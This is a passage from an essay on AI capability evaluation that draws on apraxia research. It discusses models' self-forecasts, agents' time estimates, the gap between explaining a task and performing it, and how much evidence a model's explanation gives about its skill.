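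Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the same optimism in shorter programming tasks, although most of their models distinguished solvable tasks from unsolvable ones better than chance. They also tested whether the models acted on their forecasts. A model received nine offers of work in turn and could decline any of them, earning a dollar for each success and losing one for each failure. It had a 50% chance of succeeding at each job, so accepting every offer would earn nothing on average. A model with perfect forecasts would average 50 cents per offer.

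GPT-4.1 accepted nearly as many jobs after a run of failures as before, and its profit stayed around zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to decline about half the offers and made money, even though it got no better at picking out the jobs it could do. All the models chose roughly as a rational person with the same forecasts would. Their actions matched their stated beliefs, and when they lost money, it was because those beliefs were wrong. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that models followed their own mistaken judgements about whether they needed a tool.

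The two studies of forecasts found different changes in confidence during long tasks. Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, while in the other study Claude Opus 4.5 became less confident. The studies used different models and tasks, and only Barkan and colleagues asked the working model itself for the forecast. A tester should not assume that either pattern holds for a new system.

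Agents tend to work faster than they predict. *AgentTime* (2026) compared agents' forecasts of how long 222 tasks would take with separate runs of the same tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 all gave a median forecast of 15 minutes, but their median times were 6, 10 and 13 minutes. Sol's forecast was too long for 83% of the tasks. People, by contrast, usually underestimate how long their own work will take. Agents may overestimate because the text they learned from mostly describes how long jobs take people.

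### Where apraxia is a useful guide

The strongest reason to borrow from apraxia research is its method. Clinicians test both what a patient knows about an action and whether the patient can produce it, because neither result can replace the other. Anyone who heard FP explain a corkscrew but skipped the mime would have been misled, as would anyone who watched LS's mimes but skipped the questions. Similarly, an agent's success at adding is weak evidence that it can report its method, and its poor score on TASTE is weak evidence that it would do badly with 150 attempts and a benchmark.

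Clinicians also expect failures in both directions, including patients who can perform an action they can't explain. Someone who looks only for AI systems that explain a task well but perform it badly will stop testing after a low written score. If the skill is dangerous, they could clear a system that would have succeeded with tools and repeated attempts.

Testers can also learn from the clinical examination to check for ordinary obstacles first. A neurologist who finds a paralysed hand tests the other one before diagnosing apraxia. A tester would likewise check that an agent can see the button and has permission to click it before concluding that the agent cannot apply what it knows.

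Mahowald and colleagues draw on brain damage in a similar way, but their distinction between formal and functional competence divides abilities differently. Explaining the refund rule correctly already requires some functional competence, because the facts have to be right as well as the grammar. An agent that explains the rule correctly and then refunds the wrong order has succeeded in one part of functional competence and failed in another, so a tester cannot use the distinction to predict whether understanding will lead to correct action.

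### Where it misleads

Apraxia is the loss of a skill that the patient once had. FP had presumably opened bottles for decades before his disease, so his failure pointed to damage. A language model that cannot load a simulated washing machine may never have learned how. It is closer to a trainee who has read the shop's manual but has never used its software. This difference affects what a tester can infer. If a brain injury removes one ability and spares another, that is evidence that the two depend on partly separate mechanisms, but a learner may have only one of two abilities because of what was taught first. Evidence about separate mechanisms in a model has to come from inside it. The addition study, in which researchers suppressed a feature and watched the answer change, resembles the study of brain damage more closely than any pair of benchmark scores does.

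The comparison also assumes that describing an action and performing it rely on different mechanisms. FP spoke with his mouth and mimed with his hand, so the examiner could check the hand separately for weakness. A language model produces an explanation, a program and a request to click a button in the same way, as text generated piece by piece. Writing an explanation is therefore itself an action for a model, and when the job is to write a report, the verbal test and the execution test may be almost the same. In other jobs, the two tests differ in their setting. To issue a refund, for example, an agent has to change a customer's account, and it has to choose that action in the middle of a long record of pages and earlier clicks. It may fail because it loses track of the record, a problem with no close parallel in a patient trying to mime using a hammer with an empty hand.

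A good explanation is weaker evidence of skill from a model than from a person, because models learn from text that is full of explanations. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of people who can carry out a procedure can explain it, compared with 20% of people who cannot. If half of all candidates can carry out the procedure, a correct explanation raises the probability that a candidate is one of them from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.20), or 83%. Now suppose that 90% of models that cannot carry out the procedure can still explain it, because the manual was in their training data. With the other figures unchanged, a correct explanation raises the probability only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or 51%. A wrong explanation is also less informative from a model, lowering the probability to about 33%, compared with 6% for a person.

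How much weaker the evidence is depends on the skill. Mahowald and colleagues note that people can convey a great deal of reasoning and everyday knowledge through language, so a model can learn much of it from text. How much more the text contains is an open question. Programmers leave a detailed written record of their software repairs, but few people write down how hard they grip a wet plate.

Further training can close a gap in a model much faster than most patients recover from apraxia. It often lasts for months after a stroke, so an early test result can stay useful for that long. A developer can release a new model in that time, or change the scaffold in an afternoon. Mahowald and colleagues observed in 2024 that developers had already moved from simply enlarging models to training them for particular behaviours and connecting them to other software. The rise in WebArena scores since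 2023 suggests how much such changes can improve performance.

Training that closes one gap may not close another. Developers can train a model repeatedly on work that a program can mark, but they have no such program for judging research proposals. One of *TASTE*'s creators argued that models would probably be much stronger already if practice on one benchmark of this kind carried over well to others. If so, models may continue to improve faster at execution than at judgement in research, and the gap would reflect what developers can measure more than any fixed weakness in language models.

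Medical language also makes the healthy human way of doing something the standard, so any other way looks like a symptom. Millière and Rathkopf object to this as well, arguing that testers should not conclude that a model lacks an ability merely because its method differs from people's. They recommend combining behavioural tests with studies of the model's internal workings. By their standard, Claude 3.5 Haiku can add two-digit numbers, although it doesn't use the method taught in schools. The method still matters for predicting where the model will fail. Carrying works for numbers of any length, but an estimate accurate to within five is much harder to produce for a sum of two 20-digit numbers. A tester who believed the model's claim that it carries digits would have no reason to expect errors on such long sums.
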